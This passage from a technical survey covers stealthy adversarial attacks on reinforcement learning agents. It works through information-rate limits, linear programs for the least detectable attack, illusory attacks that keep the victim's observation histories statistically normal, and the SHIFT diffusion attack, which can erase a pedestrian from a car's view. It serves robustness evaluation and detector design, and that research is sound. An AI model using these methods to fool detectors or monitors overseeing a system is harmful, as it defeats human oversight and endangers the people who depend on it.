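On the right-hand side, each replacement contributes a fixed amount. Averaging this amount over the states and actions gives an upper bound $\bar I$ on the information rate, so any attack with $\bar I \le \varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$-stealthy. The bound can be much larger than the true rate when the attacker randomises, as the heating example shows.

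| Attack | Chance of a wrong temperature | Evidence per hour by the bound | True evidence per hour | Delay when $T_0 = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Always up | 0.60 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 56 hours |
| Up or down at random | 0.60 | 0.166 | 0.020 | 460 hours |
| The same, in half of all hours | 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 1,840 hours |

To remove the mismatch in time, they replace the long-run average with a discounted one:

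$$\bar I_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t^\dagger)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

This approaches $\bar I$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it also counts the evidence from glaring manipulations at the start. The error depends on how fast the attacked system settles down. If its distance from its long-run distribution is at most $\kappa\theta^t$ after $t$ steps, and $D^*$ is the largest divergence in any state, the error is at most

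$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\kappa D^*}{\gamma(1-\theta) - (1-\gamma)\kappa}$$

provided the denominator is positive. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, this is about 12% of $D^*$ when $\gamma = 0.95$ and 2% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The attacker's reward and the evidence are now both discounted sums of fixed amounts, so the attacker faces a constrained MDP. An evaluator who knows the environment and the victim's policy can solve it as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast and reliable software exists. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies $\xi(s,a,a^\dagger)$ with which the system is in $s$, the victim chooses $a$ and the attacker substitutes $a^\dagger$. Write $g(s,a,a^\dagger)$ for the attacker's reward and $\mu$ for the distribution of the state when the attack begins. The program is

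$$\max_{\xi \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a,a^\dagger} \xi(s,a,a^\dagger)\, g(s,a,a^\dagger)$$

subject to the stealth limit

$$\sum_{s,a,a^\dagger} \xi(s,a,a^\dagger)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a^\dagger)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

and, for every $s$ and $a$, the balance condition

$$\sum_{a^\dagger}\xi(s,a,a^\dagger) = \pi(a \mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a',b} P(s \mid s',b)\,\xi(s',a',b)\Big]$$

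where $b$ runs over the replacements made in the preceding step. The balance condition makes the frequencies consistent with the environment and with the victim's fixed policy. The evaluator sets $\xi$ to zero wherever the divergence would be infinite. The version printed in Russo and Proutiere's appendix minimises the attacker's reward and leaves $\pi(a \mid s)$ out of the starting term, so implementations should use the form above.

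The solution gives the attack directly, because the probability of each replacement is its share of the frequency:

$$\nu(a^\dagger \mid s,a) = \frac{\xi(s,a,a^\dagger)}{\sum_b \xi(s,a,b)}$$

### Why the best attack is random

When evidence is limited, the attacker generally has to randomise to use the whole allowance, whereas without a limit some deterministic attack is always optimal. Suppose a quiet manipulation adds 0.1 to the evidence per step, a more damaging one adds 0.5, and the limit is an average of 0.21 per step. An attacker who always uses the same manipulation can only use the quiet one, but one who uses the damaging manipulation on 27.5% of steps and the quiet one on the rest reaches the limit exactly. The linear program has only one constraint besides the balance conditions, so it has an optimal solution that randomises for at most one combination of state and action.

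Randomising also weakens the evidence, as the heating example showed, but the linear program does not account for this. With a limit of 0.1, the program would allow interference in only 60% of hours, although evidence from random interference in every hour builds up at a true rate of just 0.02. The program's attack is valid, but a more damaging one may exist within the same limit, so the victim can look more robust than it is.

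The discounted rate can also cause an error in the other direction. In Russo and Proutiere's tests it never exceeded the long-run rate, so an attack that meets the discounted limit may reveal more than $\varepsilon$ of information per step in the long run. An evaluator can easily check this once the program has produced an attack, because calculating the attack's exact information rate requires no further optimisation.

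For small environments, the evaluator may not need the log-sum bound, although Russo and Proutiere say that the exact problem is difficult even for an attacker who cares only about long-run averages. The KL divergence is a convex function of the frequencies $\xi$, so the exact limit defines a convex set, and maximising a linear reward over it is a standard convex program. The same is true if the exact rate and the reward share a discount factor. The program is no longer linear, but general convex solvers can handle it when there are few enough states to list. The bound is more useful for large problems, because reinforcement learning methods for constrained MDPs need a cost they can calculate at each step.

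An evaluator can also subtract a penalty for evidence from the attacker's reward and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For any fixed penalty, this problem has a deterministic solution, so trying different penalties may never produce an attack that uses the whole limit.

### The inventory experiment

That happened in Russo and Proutiere's inventory example. Their shop holds up to 35 items and places an order each day, while daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. The shop pays 2 per item plus a fixed fee of 3 per order, sells items at 4 each, and pays 2 a day to store each one. To avoid leaving the shop with impossibly high stock, the attacker essentially has to cut orders, and the missing items then look like extra demand.

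The Poisson formula gives the evidence from such cuts when the shop has enough stock never to sell out:

| Items removed from each order | Evidence per day | Delay when $T_0 = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 107 days |
| 2 | 0.32 | 28 days |
| 3 | 0.69 | 13 days |

Tripling the cut multiplies the evidence by eight. An attacker limited only by a cap of three items has no reason to spread the cuts out, which helps explain why such an attack is easy to detect.

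Russo and Proutiere started their attacks on day 25, when the stock had settled into its usual pattern, and averaged the results over 100 simulations. They compared three attacks with similar effects on the victim's reward. The first two, described earlier, were the size-limited attack and the attack from the linear program with a limit of 0.21, which took about three times as long to detect. The third was a deterministic attack with a penalty for evidence.

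The penalised attack had a long-run rate of about 0.56 for every penalty weight below roughly 12 and zero for every weight above. Since 0.21 lies in the gap, changing the weight could never produce an attack at that rate, whereas the linear program got there by randomising. By the formula, the difference between 0.56 and 0.21 is the difference between 16 days and 44. (The 0.21 is a limit on the discounted upper bound, so the attack's true rate may be somewhat different.)

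They monitored the attacks with two detectors. CUSUM knew exactly how each attack changed the transitions. The other, a generalised likelihood ratio test, had to estimate the changed transitions from recent data, using 38 windows of up to 190 days. For CUSUM, they suggest setting the threshold from the acceptable probability $\delta$ of a false alarm within $m$ steps:

$$h = \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

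Allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 days gives a threshold of $h \approx 12.2$. A total that grows by 0.21 a day reaches it in about 58 days.

### The least detectable attack for a given loss

An evaluator can also turn the problem round by fixing the damage and minimising the evidence. If the attacker has to hold the victim's long-run average reward to $\rho$ or less, the problem is

$$\min_\nu\; \bar I(\pi,\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\nu,\, a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[r(s,a)] \le \rho$$

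which is again a linear program. Solving it for several values of $\rho$ shows how much warning the victim would get of each level of loss. Suppose two policies earn the same when undisturbed, but an attacker can cut the reward of one by a fifth at a rate of 0.5 and that of the other at a rate of 0.05. The first victim could detect the attack in about 18 steps, while the second would need about 184.

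The program minimises the log-sum bound on the rate, not the rate itself, so its answer is an upper limit on the smallest possible rate. An attacker may be able to do the same damage while leaving less evidence. If the evaluator measures the victim's loss by discounted reward, the rate has to be discounted in the same way, or the problem is no longer convex.

Multiplying the loss per step by the detection delay gives a rough total for the damage done before an alarm. In the heating example, always turning the command up causes about 6 extra hours at the wrong temperature before detection. Choosing up or down at random causes about 46. Choosing at random in only half the hours causes about 92, because it halves the harm per hour but cuts the evidence per hour by about three quarters. An attacker can therefore do more total damage by doing less damage per step. The log-sum bound doesn't show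 this effect, because it treats evidence as falling in proportion to harm.

### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

Listing every state is impossible when the state is a continuous quantity such as a temperature or a position, but the calculation simplifies if the system is linear and its noise is Gaussian. Russo and Proutiere's second example follows

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B(u_t + \bar u_t) + w_t$$

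where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t = Kx_t$ is the victim's action, $\bar u_t$ is the attacker's addition and $w_t$ is random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Left alone, the victim multiplies the state by $L = A + BK$ at each step, which brings it back towards zero. The attacker chooses its additions to minimise the average of

$$I_t - \beta\, x_t^\top x_t$$

where $I_t$ is the evidence at step $t$ and $\beta$ is the weight the attacker gives to pushing the state away from zero.

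In one dimension, an addition that shifts the next state by $y$ produces evidence of

$$\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Simple formulas like this are one reason for the popularity of KL divergence in work on control systems, and *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) mentions them in an article on designing detectors. With a limit of 0.21, the attacker can shift the state by $0.65\sigma$ at every step. If the victim corrects only 10% of any error per step ($L = 0.9$), these shifts add up to a displacement of $6.5\sigma$, nearly three times the state's normal spread. The system would get 99% of the way there in the 44 steps or so before detection.

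An attacker can also make the shift random. If it has mean $y$ and variance $v\sigma^2$, the evidence is

$$\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\big[v - \ln(1+v)\big]$$

For small $v$, the second term is about $v^2/4$, while the extra damage grows in proportion to $v$. A little randomness therefore adds damage while producing almost no evidence. At $v = 0.5$, the second term is 0.047 per step, compared with 0.25 under the log-sum bound.

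Russo and Proutiere prove that, for systems of any dimension, the best Gaussian attack does better than the best deterministic one whenever $\beta$ is below a threshold $\beta^*$. Both attacks have the same average shift, but the Gaussian one adds random variation of a fixed size around it. They don't claim that the Gaussian attack is the best of all possible attacks, because finding the best unrestricted distribution leads to an equation with no simple solution. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) also reports that random attacks reduce a victim's reward much more than deterministic ones. Its attacker makes the victim observe false transition dynamics, however, so the reason for the advantage may be different.

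Above $\beta^*$ there is no optimal stealthy attack, and one dimension is enough to see why. The attacker's best average shift is proportional to the current state, so it weakens the victim's correction. The attacked system multiplies the state by

$$\frac{L}{1 - 2\beta\sigma^2 P}$$

instead of $L$, where $P$ solves

$$P = 1 + \frac{L^2 P}{1 - 2\beta\sigma^2 P}$$

As $\beta$ rises, the multiplier approaches 1 in size, at which point the state stops returning to zero. Solving the quadratic equation for $P$ shows that this happens at

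$$\beta^* = \frac{(1-|L|)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Beyond that threshold, the attacker does best by destabilising the system and accepting that the victim will notice. Russo and Proutiere report a threshold of about 0.373 for a two-dimensional example whose undisturbed system has multipliers of about 0.001 and 0.134. The one-dimensional formula gives 0.375 for a multiplier of 0.134 and noise of variance 1. For a slow system with $L = 0.9$, it gives only 0.005, so an attacker who puts even a small weight on damage would abandon stealth.

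### What the theory takes for granted

The information rate is a long-run average, so it makes sense only if the attacked system settles into a stable pattern that does not depend on where it started. Russo and Proutiere assume this property, called ergodicity, and note that stable linear systems have it. A task that ends after 20 steps lacks it, as does a task in which a single mistake does permanent damage.

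A long-run average can miss important differences between attacks that fade over time. The long-run rate is zero whether the evidence at step $n$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ or $1/n^2$, but the expected total passes 9.2 at step 28 in the first case and never exceeds 1.65 in the second. In the second case, the attacker may do its harm early and never be caught. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) studies such cases and finds that the total must grow fast enough for detectors to perform well, for example faster than $\ln n$.

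The theory also assumes that the detector knows the environment's normal transition probabilities. A victim trained without a model of its environment would have to learn them first. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem.

Finally, the attacker needs noise to hide in. In the one-dimensional linear system, a shift of 0.5 becomes much easier to detect as the noise shrinks:

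| Standard deviation of the noise | Evidence per step | Delay when $T_0 = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 74 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 steps |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | Less than one step by the formula, so detection is almost immediate |

Without noise, the divergence is infinite for any shift, however small. If each action has only one possible outcome, the divergence is also infinite whenever a replacement action changes the next state, because the victim's own action could never have produced that state. On the lava grid, the action attack lowered the victim's score by 160 points, but the victim could detect it at the first forced step into lava by comparing its position with the move it had chosen.

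Noise in the environment does not help the attacker if the victim can see which action the environment carried out. *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an eavesdropper who tries to detect a change in a controlled system. When the eavesdropper sees actions as well as states, the information rate also includes the divergence between the policies before and after the change. If both policies are deterministic and differ in a state the system visits, the rate is infinite. By the same reasoning, a victim with a deterministic policy and a reliable sensor on its own motors or valves would detect an action attack the first time the attacker changed a command.

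## Stealth over everything the victim observes

A limit on the information rate only delays detection, because the evidence keeps growing. An attacker can instead limit the total evidence in everything the victim observes. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for observation attacks.

In their model, the victim keeps a history $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots)$ of its observations and actions in an episode. Let $\rho(\tau)$ be the probability of a history when nobody interferes, and $\rho_\nu(\tau)$ its probability under attack $\nu$. An $\varepsilon$-illusory attack solves

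$$\min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu\big) \le \varepsilon$$

A perfect illusory attack falsifies observations but leaves the probability of every history unchanged, so its divergence is zero.

The history does not include rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can work out its reward only from its observations and actions, so false observations also lead it to infer a false reward. Without this assumption, the victim would soon detect most of these attacks.

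### What the limit says about test errors

A detector that has to classify an episode can raise a false alarm, with probability $\alpha$, or miss an attack, with probability $\beta$. For every possible detector, including one that knows exactly how the attack works,

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)$$

This turns $\varepsilon$ into limits on what any detector can achieve:

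| $\varepsilon$ | Lowest error rate if both are equal | Most attacks caught with 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 17% |
| 1 | 18% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 99.5% |

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the inequality implies $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which allows more than one pair of error rates. A detector that never raises an alarm has rates of 0 and 1, and it does no better or worse than tossing a coin. Franzmeyer and colleagues state only that both rates are one half.

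The limit applies to one episode. If the victim can pool 50 independent episodes under the same attack, a divergence of 0.1 per episode adds up to 5, and the table no longer rules out near-certain detection. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how much data the victim will collect, so any positive $\varepsilon$ risks detection, and only a perfect attack stays hidden however long the victim watches.

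A total limit is far stricter than the per-step limits that Russo and Proutiere use. An attack at a rate of 0.092 per step stayed hidden for about 100 steps, but at that rate it would use up a total allowance of 0.1 in about one step.

### An undetectable attack in one step

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions.

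An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes the victim choose wrongly every time, but the victim sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. In the undetectable attack, the attacker misreports state 1 every time and state 2 half the time. Out of six typical episodes, two start in state 1 and four in state 2. The attacker reports both state 1 episodes as state 2 and two of the state 2 episodes as state 1, so the victim still sees state 1 twice and state 2 four times.

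The paper gives the victim's expected return as 1 without an attack, 0 under the unconstrained attack and 1/6 under the undetectable one. If wrong actions have zero reward, these figures imply that the right action has a reward of 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. If its reward were 1 in both states, the victim's expected return under the undetectable attack would be 1/3. The rewards of 2 and 0.5 also make it easy to work out the best attack for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

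| Attack | Lies in state 1 | Lies in state 2 | Victim sees state 1 | Divergence | Victim's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Undetectable | Always | 1/2 of the time | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Always | 5/6 of the time | 5/9 | 0.10 | 1/18 |
| Unconstrained | Always | Always | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0 |

With perfect stealth, this attacker still does five sixths of the possible damage. Detectors can also come close to the error limits here. Against the attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best detector with equal error rates misclassifies 40% of episodes, just above the lower limit of 39%.

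The paper reports a divergence of about 0.11 for the unconstrained attack, but calculating it with natural logarithms gives 0.23. The paper may have used base-10 logarithms, which would give 0.10.

The example also depends on the victim not observing its rewards. The undetectable attack deceives the victim in two thirds of episodes, and each time the action that should give a reward of 2 or 0.5 gives 0, so a victim that observed its true reward would detect the attack after one such episode.

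### Why the attacker has to remember its lies

Suppose the task lasts two steps and the state never changes. An attacker without memory applies the one-step rule separately at each step, so in a third of episodes it reports one state and then the other. This never happens in an undisturbed episode. An attacker that remembers its first report can avoid this by repeating it.

In longer tasks, the attacker may need to remember more than its last report. It has to balance its false reports across all the true states consistent with the victim's history, so that its reports appear in their normal proportions. The probabilities of those states depend on the whole history, so Franzmeyer and colleagues let the attacker's policy depend on the true state and on every observation and action the victim has recorded.

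This is expensive. Russo and Proutiere's attacker needs to know only the current state and the victim's current action, and an attacker limited only by a feasible set of false observations can plan with the environment's own states. On the lava grid, that means 100 states. If the attacker also has to track the history, each step multiplies the count by up to 500, for 100 possible reports and 5 actions:

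| Report the attacker is about to make | Possible combinations of true state and history |
|---|---|
| First | 100 |
| Second | 50,000 |
| Third | 25 million |
| Fourth | 12.5 billion |

Many of these combinations can never occur, but the growth is still exponential. In the master's thesis *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Jain (2024) extends the exact formulation from one time step to two and says that such attacks are hard to learn because of the dependence on the entire history.

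The linear program for constrained MDPs doesn't help either, because a false report has no fixed penalty here. How suspicious it is depends on what the attacker would have reported in other states. In the one-step task, lying in state 2 half the time adds no evidence if the attacker always lies in state 1, but if the attacker tells the truth in state 1, the same lies make state 1 appear twice as often as it should.

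### Which way round the divergence goes

KL divergence is not symmetric. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the divergence of normal histories from attacked ones, following earlier work on hiding messages in innocent-looking data, while Russo and Proutiere measure the divergence of attacked histories from normal ones. The two divergences are almost equal when an attack changes the probabilities only slightly, but they weight extreme events very differently.

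With the direction that Russo and Proutiere use, a single impossible observation makes the divergence infinite. In the other direction it need not. The forgetful attacker in the two-step task shows the victim an impossible sequence in a third of episodes, yet the divergence by Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition is only 0.42. In general, an attacker who behaves normally except for showing something impossible with probability $q$ has a divergence of

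$$-\ln(1-q)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it could do this in 9.5% of episodes. The victim would be certain of the attack in those episodes and have no evidence in the rest. Over 50 episodes, the attacker would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice.

Hiding normal events has the opposite effect. Suppose a warning light comes on in 10% of undisturbed episodes and the attacker always conceals it. The divergence as Franzmeyer and colleagues define it is infinite, because the light appears in some normal episodes but never in attacked ones. Computed in the other direction, the divergence is only 0.105. An evaluator who cares about both glaring events and missing ones should limit the divergence in both directions.

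### Learning an illusory attack

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a method called dual ascent, which turns the limit into a price. The attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{victim's return}] + \lambda\,\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) - \varepsilon\Big)$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of evidence. The algorithm alternates between improving the attack at the current price and adjusting the price. If the divergence is above $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ rises, and if it is below, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward the attacker for being noticed.) In the one-step task, where they could calculate the divergence exactly, the method kept it within $\varepsilon$.

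Calculating the divergence for a long episode requires averaging over every sequence of true states that could have produced each history. The paper derives an upper bound that is much easier to estimate, but it can be useless. The bound pairs observations with independently drawn true states. In the one-step task, this makes it infinite even for an attacker who always reports the true state, because that attacker never reports state 1 when the true state is 2.

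For their larger experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the divergence with a simpler penalty, the squared distance between each false observation and the one the simulator would predict from the victim's previous observation and action, averaged over the last 50 steps. This would be proportional to a KL divergence if the environment had Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The penalty depends on whether each false observation follows from the one before, but not on whether whole histories occur with the right probabilities. They tuned $\varepsilon$ in each environment to the sensitivity of the detector they were testing against. The error limits in the first table therefore don't apply to these learned attacks. The experiments show that one detector missed them, which is weaker evidence than a limit on all detectors.

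### Results on four control tasks

The victims had to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), hold a pendulum upright (Pendulum), or make a simulated body run (Hopper and HalfCheetah). Each had a published detector trained on normal episodes, with a CUSUM rule tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them. For every attack, the researchers ran 200 episodes with each of five random seeds.

They compared three main attacks. The size-limited attack is the planned attack of Zhang and colleagues (2021), which does not try to avoid leaving evidence. Both it and the learned illusory attack could change each observation by at most 0.2, with observations scaled by their largest value.

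The perfect illusory attack had a much looser limit of 1 and needed no training. It replaces the first observation with its mirror image, which is just as likely because the starting positions are symmetrical. It then shows the victim a simulation that continues from this false start and responds to the victim's actions. In CartPole, the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over. The attack ignores the true state after the start, so it needs to remember only the last observation it showed and the victim's last action. This makes it simple to run but probably not the most damaging undetectable attack.

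Each cell gives the victim's average return, with the share of episodes the detector flagged in brackets.

| Task | No attack | Size-limited attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
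| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The learned attack did almost as much damage as the size-limited one in CartPole and about two thirds as much in the other tasks, while the detector flagged it about as rarely as it flagged normal episodes. The perfect attack's damage varied more, cutting nearly all of the victim's return in HalfCheetah but less than a third in Hopper.

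Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the smallest change it can. In CartPole, with a size limit of 0.05, this attack barely affected the victim, which still scored 485 out of 500, but the detector flagged 87% of episodes. The perfect attack made far larger changes and did not raise the alarm rate.

The illusory attacks scored much higher than the other attacks when every flagged episode counted as zero for the attacker. This scoring assumes that an alarm prevents all the harm. In CartPole, where the victim earns a point for every step the pole stays up, the size-limited attack ended the episode in about nine steps, so an alarm might come too late to help.

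The zero for HalfCheetah is itself suspicious, since about 31 of 1,000 normal episodes should trigger the detector. The learned attack probably triggered none because the penalty favours easily predicted observations, which are more regular than genuine ones. A victim who checked for too few anomalies as well as too many could eventually notice the attack. The perfect attack, which copies the normal probabilities instead of minimising prediction errors, triggered the detector at the normal rate.

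A perfect illusory attack, like a stealthy action attack, needs some randomness to go undetected. In these four tasks, the random starting position provides it.

### Can people see the difference?

The researchers also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate-level students who did not know the study's purpose. Each participant watched an introductory video of the undisturbed system, then judged whether each of 42 clips showed the same system. Each task had six clips of each kind, lasting 100 frames for Pendulum and 10 for CartPole. The figures are the shares of clips that participants judged to show a different system.

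| Clips | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Learned illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Size-limited attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Smallest-change attack | – | 83.3% | 83.3% |

People clearly noticed the ordinary attacks, but the result for illusory attacks is less certain. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no significant difference between how often participants flagged illusory attacks and normal clips, but a study this small would miss a moderate difference. The percentages match 108 judgements of each kind across both tasks, which corresponds to nine participants rather than ten. That gives a margin of error on the difference of about 13 percentage points either way, and more if some participants were generally more suspicious than others. Participants also flagged a third of the normal clips, so they had not learned the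 tasks well. Somebody who worked with the system every day might do better.

### Changing what an image shows

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that illusory attacks don't scale to images, where one observation contains thousands of numbers. It presents SHIFT, an attack that aims for plausible images instead of exact probabilities.

SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The researchers train the model on undisturbed episodes to produce the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, they steer the model towards frames that make the victim choose a low-value action. A second network, trained to recognise normal frames, keeps the result realistic.

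SHIFT has two versions, and either could make a car keep driving toward a pedestrian on a crosswalk. SHIFT-O works from the true recent frames and changes an important detail, so the victim sees the same street without the pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the victim sees an imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crosswalk.

The researchers compared attacks on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. An undefended agent scores 34.1 when not attacked. The victim in this table used a diffusion model to clean up its observations. Two detectors checked for unusually large changes between consecutive frames. One flagged three outliers in a row, the other used a CUSUM rule, and both gave the same result for every attack.

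| Attack | Victim's score | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (PGD), at most 1/255 per pixel | 30.0 | Undetected |
| Pixel noise (PGD), at most 15/255 per pixel | 29.0 | Detected |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 | Undetected |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | Undetected |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | Undetected |

SHIFT-I did by far the most damage of the attacks that escaped detection. But these detectors were not hard to escape, since six of the eleven attacks in the full comparison did so, including a crude rotation of the whole picture. The paper reports only whether each attack was detected, without error rates, and only for this game.

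A third detector, DIRE, tries to recognise images made by diffusion models. It flagged 98% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95% in Freeway, but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's frames. The researchers suspect that steering the model pushes its images away from the pattern DIRE looks for. They trained the classifier on ordinary generated frames, so a victim who trained it on SHIFT's frames might catch many more.

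The paper also scores realism by how well a network can reconstruct each frame, and SHIFT does best on this measure. But SHIFT uses the same kind of score to adjust its frames while generating them, so we would expect it to do well. A network not used in the attack would give a fairer test.

### Is a plausible history a statistically normal one?

The paper calls a false frame "history-aligned" if, after matching it to the nearest genuine state, that state could have come next:

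$$\Pr(\text{state} \mid \text{recent observations}) > 0$$

This condition rules out impossible frames but doesn't limit how often an attacker shows unlikely ones. In the one-step task, an attacker who always lies meets it, because both states are possible at the start of any episode. Yet over 100 episodes the victim would see state 1 about 67 times instead of 33, which is overwhelming evidence of an attack. Russo and Proutiere need roughly this kind of plausibility for their information rate to be finite, but it doesn't make the rate small.

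SHIFT-I partly resembles a perfect illusory attack. If a model had learned the exact probabilities of the next frame, and the attacker drew frames from it without steering, the victim's history would be statistically normal. Steering makes harmful frames more likely, and the paper does not measure by how much. SHIFT-I also withholds the victim's last action from the model to give it more freedom, so the next frame may show the result of an action the victim didn't take, such as a car drifting left after the victim steered right. The tests could not reveal this mismatch because none of the three detectors compares frames with actions.

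SHIFT-O has a different weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames breaks the continuity of the scene, and a victim with enough knowledge of traffic could notice. The researchers describe a trade-off between changing the meaning of an image, fitting the history and staying close to the truth. They say existing attacks achieve at most two of these, but they have not proved that achieving all three is impossible.

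SHIFT-I does not keep its falsified observations close to the true ones, so a single genuine frame can expose the attack. A perfect illusory attack is just as vulnerable, because its stealth guarantee covers only the observations that the attacker controls. In CartPole, the victim can't tell from its falsified readings that the pole has fallen, but one working sensor outside the attacker's control would show it.

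## Computing the attack on large agents and checking the result

Exact planning finds the best attack when the evaluator knows the environment and the victim and can list every state. Many agents are too large for that. An Atari agent that takes four 84-by-84 frames as input receives 28,224 numbers at every step, which have too many combinations to list. For such agents, the evaluator has to search for an attack, and a poor search can miss the best one.

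| Method | What the evaluator needs | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | The transition probabilities, the victim's policy and a short enough list of states | The worst-case value, to any chosen accuracy |
| Reinforcement learning of the attack | Many trial episodes with the victim | An attack that does the measured damage, and the worst case only if training finds the best solution |
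| One-step gradient attack | The victim's network and a little computation per step | An attack that does the measured damage, with no promise that even a perfect solution is the worst case |

Sun and colleagues distinguish the last two methods by whether the attack has an "optimal formulation", meaning that every exact solution of its objective is an optimal attack. Reinforcement learning that maximizes the victim's lost reward has an optimal formulation, but this does not guarantee that training will reach an exact solution.

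One-step attacks fail the test because they optimize something other than the victim's total reward. The gradient attack of Huang and colleagues lowers the probability of the victim's most likely action. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) makes the victim's action probabilities as different as possible from normal. Robust Sarsa trains its own estimate of what each action is worth to the victim, then steers the victim towards actions with low estimates. Sun and colleagues sort such attacks into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest attack.

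### Learning the attack by trial and error

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to be the attacker. At each step, the network takes in the true state and outputs a change to the observation. The program clips the changed observation to the permitted set and passes it to the victim. If the victim earns $r$, the attacker earns $-r$. After each batch of steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the attacking network. The method doesn't require access to the victim's internals, so it also works on an agent that the evaluator can only run. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker memory when the victim had memory.

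The learned attack is called "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the optimal solution. To get close, the researchers trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the victim's lowest reward. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the victim's average reward was 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the Robust Sarsa attack and −872 under the strongest learned attack.

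Reporting the lowest of many noisy averages can overstate the damage. Episode rewards on Ant had a standard deviation of 436, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 62. If 100 equally good attackers each ran for 50 episodes, the lowest average would fall about 155 points below the true one by chance. An evaluator can remove this error by rerunning the chosen attacker on new episodes.

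### Searching over behaviour instead of images

The attacking network must output as many numbers as the observation contains, which makes learning slow when the observation is an image. But a false observation affects the victim only through the actions it causes, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts. A "director" learns by trial and error how the victim's behaviour should change. An "actor" then looks for a permitted observation that produces the change, which doesn't require learning by trial and error.

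If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director simply names an action $\hat a$. The actor then solves

$$\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat a \mid \tilde s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\Big]$$

where $\pi(a \mid \tilde s)$ is the score that the victim's network gives to action $a$ when it sees $\tilde s$. If the maximum is above zero, the victim takes $\hat a$.

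For a victim that chooses its actions at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as "less of the first action, more of the second". The actor then shifts them as far that way as the permitted observations allow. The director doesn't have to choose how far to go, because Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies at the outer limit. Roughly, shifting the probabilities in one state along a straight line either keeps lowering the victim's value or keeps raising it, so the attacker never does better by stopping partway.

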